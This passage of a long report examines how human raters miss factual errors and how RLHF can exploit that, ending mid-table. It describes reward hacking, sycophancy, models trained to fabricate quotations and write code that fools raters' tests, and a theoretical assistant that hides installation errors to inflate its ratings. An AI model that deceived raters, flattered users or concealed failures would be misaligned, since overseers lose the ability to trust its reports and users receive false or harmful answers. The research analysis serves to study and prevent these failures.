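Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure encouraged models to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even if these did not represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. Menick and colleagues described the same problem, giving the example of citing one study without mentioning that several others had failed to replicate it. They did not think a list of approved websites would solve it, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could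 cover every subject.

Both suggested debate, in which a model also looks for evidence against the answer. In the medicine example, an opponent would only have to quote the next sentence. Showing the rater the whole paragraph would work just as well there, but not for the unreplicated study, where the contrary evidence is on other pages. Some true claims can't be supported by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues point out that showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would mean going through every president's occupations.

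### Raters who must search

By 2025 at least one developer had reversed GopherCite's rule against searching. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI prepared human judgements for a family of reward models. Its raters must use a search engine for tasks that involve fact-checking. They can also consult leading AI assistants and specialised models for subjects such as mathematics, and for code they have a language model run the program and check the result. They may not leave the labelling entirely to a language model, and they remain responsible for the final verdict. Liu and colleagues still call this human annotation, and use the results as gold labels to guide language models that label far more data.

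A rater who searches can find the sentence about people over 65, which a rater confined to GopherCite's screen cannot. Different raters may also find different pages, so their agreement is somewhat better evidence than agreement about a single quotation. But each rater now has to decide which pages to trust. GopherCite's raters avoided this problem because their instructions were to assume that Wikipedia was correct.

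Liu and colleagues compared three ways of working in the first of their eight rounds of data collection. The same raters labelled three similar sets of data. A reward model's average score on standard tests started at 71.0, and the researchers measured how much each set improved it.

| What raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on each pair, written by a language model | 1.1 |
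| The full procedure, with search and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The three sets of data had already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before the experiment, so the first gain could be chance. The 2.1-point gain from notes to the full procedure is less likely to be chance. But that step introduced search engines, AI assistants and detailed labelling rules together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also isn't purely a measure of factual accuracy, because the tests cover other qualities, such as safety.

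### Answers that no single page contains

Some questions require a rater to combine many sources. *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) contains 302 such tasks with verified answers. A task might begin with a list of every film that has earned over $1 billion, then ask which gave the highest return, what its most important award was and in which city it received that award. *VeriWeb* is a benchmark for testing AI systems that search the web, not a training pipeline, and it leaves its possible use as training data to future work. It still documents what it takes to establish a reliable answer to a long question.

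People chose a few sample tasks in each subject, and a language model used them to generate many more. Annotators kept those that were clear, meaningful and feasible, and the model divided them into subtasks. After automatic filtering and several rounds of checking by models, annotators carried out the remaining tasks themselves in a browser, adjusting the subtasks where necessary and recording the screen and every action. The team then checked the recordings automatically and by hand, and discarded any that failed.

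A VeriWeb task has 4.3 subtasks on average, and completing the whole task took an average of 272.5 recorded steps, such as mouse clicks and keyboard inputs. Someone checking a finished answer with good references might need far fewer steps. But looking up only the final fact isn't enough, because an early wrong result can make everything after it wrong. VeriWeb has a verified answer for each subtask, so a grader can see where an attempt went wrong.

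### When raters ask a language model

When several raters consult the same AI assistant, each may become more accurate while the panel becomes less so. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors. They have an assistant that is right 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Each rater copies its verdict on some items and judges the rest alone. With these invented figures, the results are:

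| Verdicts copied from the assistant | One rater is right | Majority of five is right | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 24% |
| Half, at random | 80% | 88% | 45% |
| All | 85% | 85% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at individual accuracy and agreement would conclude that the assistant was a success. If it were right more than 90% of the time, copying it would be more accurate than using five independent raters, but then there would be no reason to pay five people to copy it. Giving raters different assistants would probably help less than a developer might hope, because different language models often make the same mistakes, as the nine AI judges described earlier did.

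Gold labels can catch these shared errors only if people make them without relying on the same assistant. Skywork's procedure allows assistants in making the gold labels, so its ban on full reliance is important. Even a rater who doesn't use an assistant is not entirely independent, because a language model writes the notes supplied with each pair, including criteria for deciding that case. For the gold labels, people edit and verify these notes.

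Liu and colleagues' comparison is some evidence that AI help and search together can improve the data, but it measured reward models, so it doesn't show how often raters simply adopted the assistant's verdict. A developer could measure this by recording raters' verdicts before and after they consult the assistant, on gold items where the assistant is known to be wrong.

It also matters whether raters rely on an assistant's sources or its summary. In *VeriWeb*, GPT-5 classified the failures of several 2025 research systems. For OpenAI's o3-based deep research system, 63% of the failures were misinformation and only 3% were failures to find the relevant sources. The tasks were unusually difficult, and newer systems may fail differently. But with an assistant like that, raters have a good chance of catching its mistakes if they open the sources it finds, and will pass them on if they copy its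 summary.

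## Errors raters miss and what training does with them, from 2023

A rater who has no doubts about an answer has little reason to open its sources. There is good evidence that such raters miss factual errors even when they could have checked. A separate claim, often conflated with this one, is that training then steers the model towards the errors they miss. That claim follows from a simple argument, but the best-known experiment on it has serious flaws.

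### Confident wording

In one experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave five language models hidden instructions about tone. Some told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, others to sound cautious and unsure. The models summarised news, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the results were:

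| Hidden instruction | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, but raters reported them in about a third as many. Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in the authoritative answers.

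The sample was split among five versions of the instructions, including two about simple and complex language, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as that between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The instructions asked these raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to check two answers for seven kinds of error, so they can't have searched much.

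In a companion test, the researchers sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But they also tended to mark these misplaced answers as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgement of the facts, and a confident tone may make an answer seem more factual.

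When raters checked for specific errors first, their overall scores reflected almost every kind of error somewhat more closely than those of raters who gave only an overall score. Developers who want the overall score to reflect factual accuracy can therefore ask raters about it first, as OpenAI did with WebGPT.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe, even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They also analysed existing preference comparisons and found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models preferred convincingly written sycophantic answers to correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

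Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the model in the human part of that research was explicitly instructed to deceive. That part therefore shows how raters cope with deliberate deception, but is less informative about how often ordinary answers fool them. The analysis of existing comparisons doesn't have this weakness.

Sycophancy is particularly hard to catch when raters judge their own conversations with the model, as they did in Anthropic's early data collection. An answer that repeats a rater's own false belief gives the rater no reason to check it.

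### Six sources of unreliable labels

Anthropic published the comparisons from that project, and many researchers have since trained models on them. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the raters' choices with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight models gave the higher score to the answer the rater had rejected on 7% of the comparisons, and five to seven did so on another 19%.

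Yeh and colleagues call these "gold" reward models, but their scores are not gold labels in the sense used here, because nobody had checked them against the facts. The models were also trained on preference data, so if most raters prefer a falsehood, all eight models may well score it higher too, and the comparison would look reliable. The method is therefore better at finding careless labels than errors that most raters share.

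To learn what had gone wrong, the researchers drew 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the models. Three people judged each one again and explained their reasoning. Unlike the original raters, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". From their notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

| Source | Label contradicted by all eight models and by the new raters | Both answers bad | New raters disagreed |
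|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Spotting the plain mistakes took no research. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions, and the rater chose an answer that suggested board games again. The percentages in the first column are rough because they come from at most 40 comparisons, but carelessness was clearly common among the worst labels.

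False information appears only in the last row, which groups it with irrelevance. That row accounts for 36% of the cases where both answers were bad. The original rater had to choose one anyway. More careful raters wouldn't solve this, because neither choice is right. The developer has to let raters reject both answers, and then either drop the comparison or pay someone to write a correct answer.

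### From a missed error to reward hacking

When a reward model overrates certain falsehoods, training makes those falsehoods more common. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

The ideal solution to the training formula from the start of the report multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers on some subject are correct, 45% contain errors that raters notice, and 5% contain errors that raters miss. Correct answers score 1, answers with noticed errors score 0, and answers with missed errors score 1.41. The extra 0.41 is the lead calculated earlier for a falsehood that 60% of raters choose.

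| β | Correct | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 67% | 22% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 9% | 17% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.3% | 44% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 1.35 |

At first, training mostly removes obvious errors, and accuracy improves. Then hidden errors begin to displace correct answers. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would not see when accuracy starts to fall. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, but the same thing can happen whenever some falsehoods score higher than the truth. In a real case, Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers for a high reward score sometimes made them more sycophantic and less truthful.

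The result is much better if raters like hidden errors only as much as correct answers, so that both score 1. Accuracy then approaches 91% as β falls and never drops back, but raters miss nearly all the remaining errors. A model can therefore become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to detect, so researchers have to measure both accuracy and how detectable the errors are to show that training did harm.

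### Testing raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured both. The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for its problem, an average of 34.

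They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from human judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts did with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

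The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronic engineering. They judged answers to 250 questions on each task. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Their false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

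| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | Raters' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, raters did worse after training than random guessing would have. The researchers calculated false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to the model learning to answer the easier questions correctly.

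Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and it was better at inventing evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its code was clear enough that a rater could easily find the fault.

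### Whether short time limits explain the result

The limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. Raters also didn't put less effort into checking the trained models. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the models were trained. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained models (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

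But the time limits probably made the trained models' methods more effective. Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. A rater with an hour could look for a quotation in the passage, but one with three minutes may not be able to tell whether it is invented or omits something important. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so nobody knows how much of the 24-point increase would remain with more time. I expect longer limits would help more with invented quotations than with the programs, where raters may not think of the test that fails.

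Software can also remove some of the pressure. A restriction like GopherCite's would have prevented the invented quotations, though not the selective ones.

Three minutes isn't unusually short for this kind of work. The crowd workers who missed errors in authoritative answers typically spent less than three minutes on two answers, though WebGPT's raters took longer.

### What the model and the reward model could see

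Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, there is not enough information to tell whether the argument is true.

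The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 86 to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the model usually couldn't find the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

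They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they left out part of the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

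They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human raters. They also found that the programming model had received incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems and could write no more than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately to make the rating setup realistic. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model without access to the source, since raters often lack access too, but a weaker one for hiding most of the passage from the model answering the question. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

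The raters' results are still valid measurements of how well people detect these models' mistakes, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce such models. In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct. Its accuracy improved, and raters' false-positive rate rose much less. The two teams' results suggest that training makes models more persuasive rather than more accurate mainly when the reward can't distinguish truth from falsehood. The programming experiment is probably the better warning for developers, because its reward depended partly on correctness and closely resembled what raters checked.

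### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful rater can also reward the wrong behaviour if part of it is out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The theory covers the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object and AI agents that browse websites or run programs in the background.

The theory uses the following terms, slightly simplified:

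- The state *s* is everything that happened, including what the rater couldn't see.
- The observation *O(s)* is what the rater saw. Different states can produce the same observation.
- The true return *G(s)* is how good the outcome really was.
- The belief *B(s′ | o)* is the probability that the rater gives to each possible state *s′* after observing *o*.

The rater estimates the return by averaging over the states that could lie behind the observation:

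G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over all possible states *s′*. Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose according to these estimates, with the same random variation as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant that makes no difference. Training favours the policy, or way of acting, whose results look best on average.

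Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose one policy shows errors, another hides them, and the installation works 60% of the time under either (the numbers here are invented). A success is worth 10, and a failure with a visible error is worth 0 because the user knows about it. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user carries on with broken software.

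When no error appears, the rater believes there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The estimated return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. When an error appears, the estimate is 0.

| Policy | True average return | Average return the rater infers |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2 |
| Hide errors | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 | 7 |

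The worse policy earns more reward. This rater already suspects that some errors are hidden, but would have to be much more suspicious to change the result. Hiding errors earns more reward as long as the rater thinks the chance of success is more than one in three when the screen shows no errors.

The rater would judge correctly if she knew which policy was in use. With the hiding policy, she would know that 40% of clean screens hide a failure, and would estimate its return at 4. With the other policy, she would know that a clean screen always means success, and would estimate 6. But raters comparing individual results rarely know which policy produced them.

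Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary reports of success. They prove that if the state fully determines the observation, any policy produced by training that is not truly the best shows at least one of these faults.

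A developer who knows what raters can't see and what they believe about it can sometimes correct the reward. In other cases, different returns would lead raters to make exactly the same choices, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which return is right. The developer then has to show raters more of what happened, as with GopherCite's selective quotations.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In a well-known commercial case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

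That account's main explanation, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), is that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who reacts to a reply straight away is in much the same position as the rater watching the software installation. The user can tell whether advice to leave his job is encouraging, but won't know for months whether it was good. Judging replies after their consequences are known would address this more directly than reading them more carefully.

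Unlike paid raters, users have no instructions to check facts, and no developer tests them on gold items. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but consider this importantly different from training on paid raters' judgements. The rollback is therefore better evidence of the risks of training on users' immediate reactions than of trained raters' failures. Most of the behaviour OpenAI describes was bad encouragement rather than false statements of fact.

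### Newer measurements

Sycophancy persists. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained seldom abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

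Raters' preferences may not have caused the problem. The later stages of training also include imitation of example answers, and if these show assistants politely giving way, a model could learn to do the same without a reward model. Yao and colleagues also identify a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, and note that earlier researchers had found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained. Correcting raters' factual mistakes may therefore remove only part of the sycophancy.

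Tests of this kind usually measure a model's answers rather than how people judge them. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticise the field for not studying how people perceive the answers. To find out whether training still makes errors harder for raters to catch, researchers would need to repeat the before-and-after test on current models. The model and the reward model would both need the full source, and some raters would need enough time to read it.

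## Who does the checking and what it costs, 2022 to 2026

Reading a long source properly can take a quarter of an hour, and the developer pays for that time at a rate that depends on whom it hires. Since 2022, developers have increasingly hired doctors, lawyers and engineers to judge and correct answers in their own fields.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Most raters in the early experiments were generalists found through Scale AI, Upwork or Mechanical Turk. Large companies kept using generalists when chatbots became products. In 2023, contractors at the outsourcing firms Appen and Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, reportedly for as little as $14 an hour, a figure from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. According to a passage quoted by the technology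 site OSnews, the contractors judged answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes.

By 2026 developers could hire doctors to check medical answers using what they already knew, such as the correct dose of a drug. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions as a patient or a doctor might, and intervenes when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Like other experts, she also helps write the criteria for grading answers.

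Chiao works through Mercor, one of several companies that recruit such people for AI developers. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting firm that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business after many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

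Meta now owns part of Scale AI, which supplied raters for the 2019 summaries and runs the platforms Outlier and Remotasks. Surge AI runs DataAnnotation and supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Handshake and Micro1 compete with them. A PitchBook analyst quoted by Gold valued this market at no less than $17 billion.

The companies' descriptions of their workforces are partly advertising, and they don't show how many qualified people check any particular kind of answer. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records.

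Mercor's own figures suggest that most of its experts work part-time. The company says it pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, as reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $930 per contractor per week, or a little over eight hours' work at Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour.

### What the work pays

The $111 average comes from Mercor's page for experts, as cited by the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The other figures below come from Mercor's guide *AI Trainer Salary*. Mercor compiled the guide from job sites and its own vacancies, and uses it to recruit workers.

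| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Entry level, including general rating of answers | $12–25 |
| Middle level, including rating within a subject | $25–53 |
| Specialists, such as doctors and lawyers | $75–200 |
| Average for all AI trainers | $31 |
| Average on Mercor | $111 |

ZipRecruiter, one of the job sites that Mercor drew on, gave a slightly lower general average of $27.04 on its *Professional Ai Trainer* page in June 2026. Estimates for Mercor itself vary more. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has given an average of around $125, while Sacra, an investment research site, cites earlier disclosures of more than $85.

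Some people earn far less than any of these averages. Dagens PS relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour. Workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

### What it costs to check a sentence

A simple formula gives the wage bill:

cost = items × ratings per item × hourly pay / ratings per hour

A realistic speed for checking single sentences is 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. People recruited through the research platform Prolific worked at this speed in the first experiment of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where they judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

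Checking one sentence therefore costs about $7 at $31 an hour (5.5 × 31 / 25.2) and about $24 at $111 an hour. These are estimates for a hypothetical workforce, because the pay and speed figures come from different groups of workers. A doctor, for example, might work faster because she recognises a wrong dose immediately, or slower because she notices complications that a generalist would miss.

The real cost could be higher for two reasons. First, Jain and colleagues recruited raters for 800 hours to check 1,918 sentences, about 25 minutes per sentence, but discarded many ratings so that fast workers would not dominate the results. Counting all those hours raises the cost to about $13 at the lower wage and $46 at the higher one. Second, an intermediary charges more than it pays its workers. Sacra estimates that Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70% of its gross revenue. At that rate, $24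 in wages would cost the developer $35 to $40.

Several cheap ratings can also be worse value than one expensive one. In the experiment, a single rating was right 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict 80.6%. At $31 an hour, the extra ratings cost about $5.50 per sentence, or roughly $100 for each additional sentence judged correctly.

The $7 a developer spends on 5.5 generalist ratings could buy 3.7 minutes of an expert's time at $111 an hour. The expert is the better choice if she is right more than 81% of the time with that much time per item. Her advantage should be greatest on plausible falsehoods that most generalists believe.

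### Why people cannot check every training sample

A reinforcement learning run with 300 steps and 32,768 sampled answers per step would produce 9,830,400 answers. Each step would have about as many answers as InstructGPT had prompts for its entire reinforcement learning stage.

At 25.2 ratings an hour, checking every sample once by hand would take about 390,000 hours, or 195 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Wages would come to about $12 million at $31 an hour, or $43 million at $111. These estimates assume that checking an answer takes no longer than checking one sentence. If each answer contained ten factual sentences, the work would take 3.9 million hours.

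Hiring more people would not remove the delay, because the model has to learn from the scores for one step before the next can begin. Even with 1,300 raters working at once, each step would take an hour, and all of them would have to be available for 300 hours of training.

WebGPT's raters spent about 3,600 hours on all its comparisons, less than a hundredth of the time this run would need. That was feasible because the comparisons trained a reward model, which could then score any number of answers. Automated fact-checkers similarly save human time. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports checking a whole answer in under five seconds on average during training.

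People can still check a sample of the automated verdicts. Checking 1,000 sentences, with 5.5 ratings each, would take about 218 hours and cost $6,800 at $31 an hour. If the automated checker is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of that size would normally estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, provided the human verdicts were correct. But the majority verdicts in Jain and colleagues' first experiment were wrong on nearly a fifth of the sentences, so comparing the checker's verdicts with them could not reliably measure an error rate of 10%. The money would be better spent on fewer sentences and more careful gold labels.

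### Google's contracted raters

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Google's Gemini, used to let them skip questions outside their expertise, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, TechCrunch cited internal guidance in reporting that Google had ended this practice. Under the new rule, described in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. One contractor had thought that skipping a question improved accuracy by passing it to someone better qualified.

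Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, a missed error does not directly train Gemini to repeat it. It can still make Gemini look more accurate than it is, and so influence which version Google prefers. The notes would help if Google used those raters' verdicts on style but not on facts. Google did not say in its reply whether it does this.

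In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had illegally barred raters from discussing their pay and had fired one for starting such conversations. According to the union, GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people doing this kind of work for Google (Fortune, 2025). The company declined to comment for an article about its raters in The Nation (2025) that May. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites media reports that more Gemini raters were fired in September.

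The complaint is about pay, but it may also matter for accuracy. Raters are often the first to see that an instruction is producing bad verdicts, and those who fear being fired for complaining about pay may not report faulty instructions either.

### Shorter deadlines and secret clients

Professionals on the newer platforms also describe pressure. The reporter for the 凤凰网 feature interviewed more than 30 workers, and nearly all of those who had worked for Mercor said projects became more demanding over time while permitted hours and pay fell. One retail specialist wrote requests designed to make a model fail. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder, although the data companies strictly forbid using AI.

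In the cost formula, reducing the time from eight hours to three and a half cuts the wage bill by 56%. The saving appears in the accounts immediately, but any loss of accuracy may go unnoticed unless someone checks the work. A screenwriter told the same reporter that he switched off his timer to read instructions and kept working without pay when he exceeded the limit. His recorded speed was therefore higher than his real speed, and a manager reading the records would conclude that the limit was reasonable.

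The companies say they need tracking software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. The concern about AI is legitimate, because a client who pays for an expert's judgement should not receive a chatbot's. But in the retail specialist's case, the shorter deadline seems to have encouraged the use of AI.

A communications specialist interviewed by the Turkish news site Bianet described a similar project for a leading AI developer. The client sharply reduced the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. In the 2020 summarisation project, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions themselves.

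Projects can also end without warning. The 凤凰网 feature describes a Mercor worker whose project was paused two days after she started and cancelled a few days later. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over.

Workers often don't know whose model they are training or why. Managers refer only to "the client", and contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer may want to hide its plans from competitors, and raters who don't know which company made an answer can't favour that company. Keeping the purpose secret is harder to justify, because raters may need it to judge an answer. A rater judging medical answers, for example, needs to know whether they are for patients or doctors, since a dose that is safe in a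 hospital may be dangerous at home.

Some of these disputes have reached the courts. According to Bianet, Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included not paying workers for waiting time and misclassifying them as contractors. Surge faces similar claims about classification and wages.

### Whether better conditions would reduce errors

More time would let raters look for contradicting sources, which a three-minute deadline leaves little time to do. Better pay could attract people who know the subject and persuade them to stay. Steadier work would let them learn from their mistakes, and paying them for time past the deadline would give them less reason to guess or ask a chatbot.

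However, the accounts of working conditions come from interviews and documents, which show that some workers face these pressures but don't measure how many mistakes result. Wen and colleagues' three-minute test had no comparison group with more time, so the link between tight deadlines and factual errors is still mainly an inference.

Jain and colleagues tested part of the argument by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The ratings covered the 280 sentences on which the team's automated checker was least confident. Without AI help, raters offered the bonus averaged 68.9% accuracy, against 67.3% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also made raters slower, without a clear overall gain in accuracy.

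The difference was larger on sentences that the automated checker had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people. Raters were 67.1% accurate on these with the bonus and 61.4% without it. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating. The 80% target may also have discouraged some raters, since it was well above the average accuracy on these sentences. An accuracy bonus also differs from a higher wage, which might attract better raters.

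Practice may make raters more accurate. In a later experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of checking facts, individual accuracy without AI help was 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first experiment. Raters also worked at about half the original speed, averaging 13.0 ratings an hour. That average includes three groups with AI help, which itself slows people down, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from taking longer. At that speed and $31 an hour, a sentence with 5.5 ratings costs about $13 instead of $7. But the average single rating in the later experiment was more accurate than the majority verdict in the first, and one rating would cost only about $2.40. A developer who cancels a project and recruits new raters for the next one may therefore save on wages but lose the experience that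 made single ratings accurate enough to use alone.

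## Automated fact-checkers in place of raters, from 2023

Even experienced raters can check only a small fraction of the answers a model writes during training, so since 2023 researchers have built automated fact-checkers. These programs judge whether claims are true, usually by giving a language model access to a search engine or an encyclopedia. Researchers first used them to compare models, and soon began using their scores as training rewards. People still have to judge claims themselves to test whether a fact-checker works, and they make mistakes too.

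### One answer, claim by claim

Most automated fact-checkers work in four steps. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one thing, rewriting them where necessary so they make sense on their own. The program then searches for evidence on each claim. A language model compares each claim with its evidence, and the program combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a user asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and a model replies:

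> There is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The number is 119, which also reaches the fire service. The hospital may charge for treatment.

The first sentence comes from a real model answer, translated from Japanese by Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. The second is invented. A fact-checker might process the reply like this:

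| Claim | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
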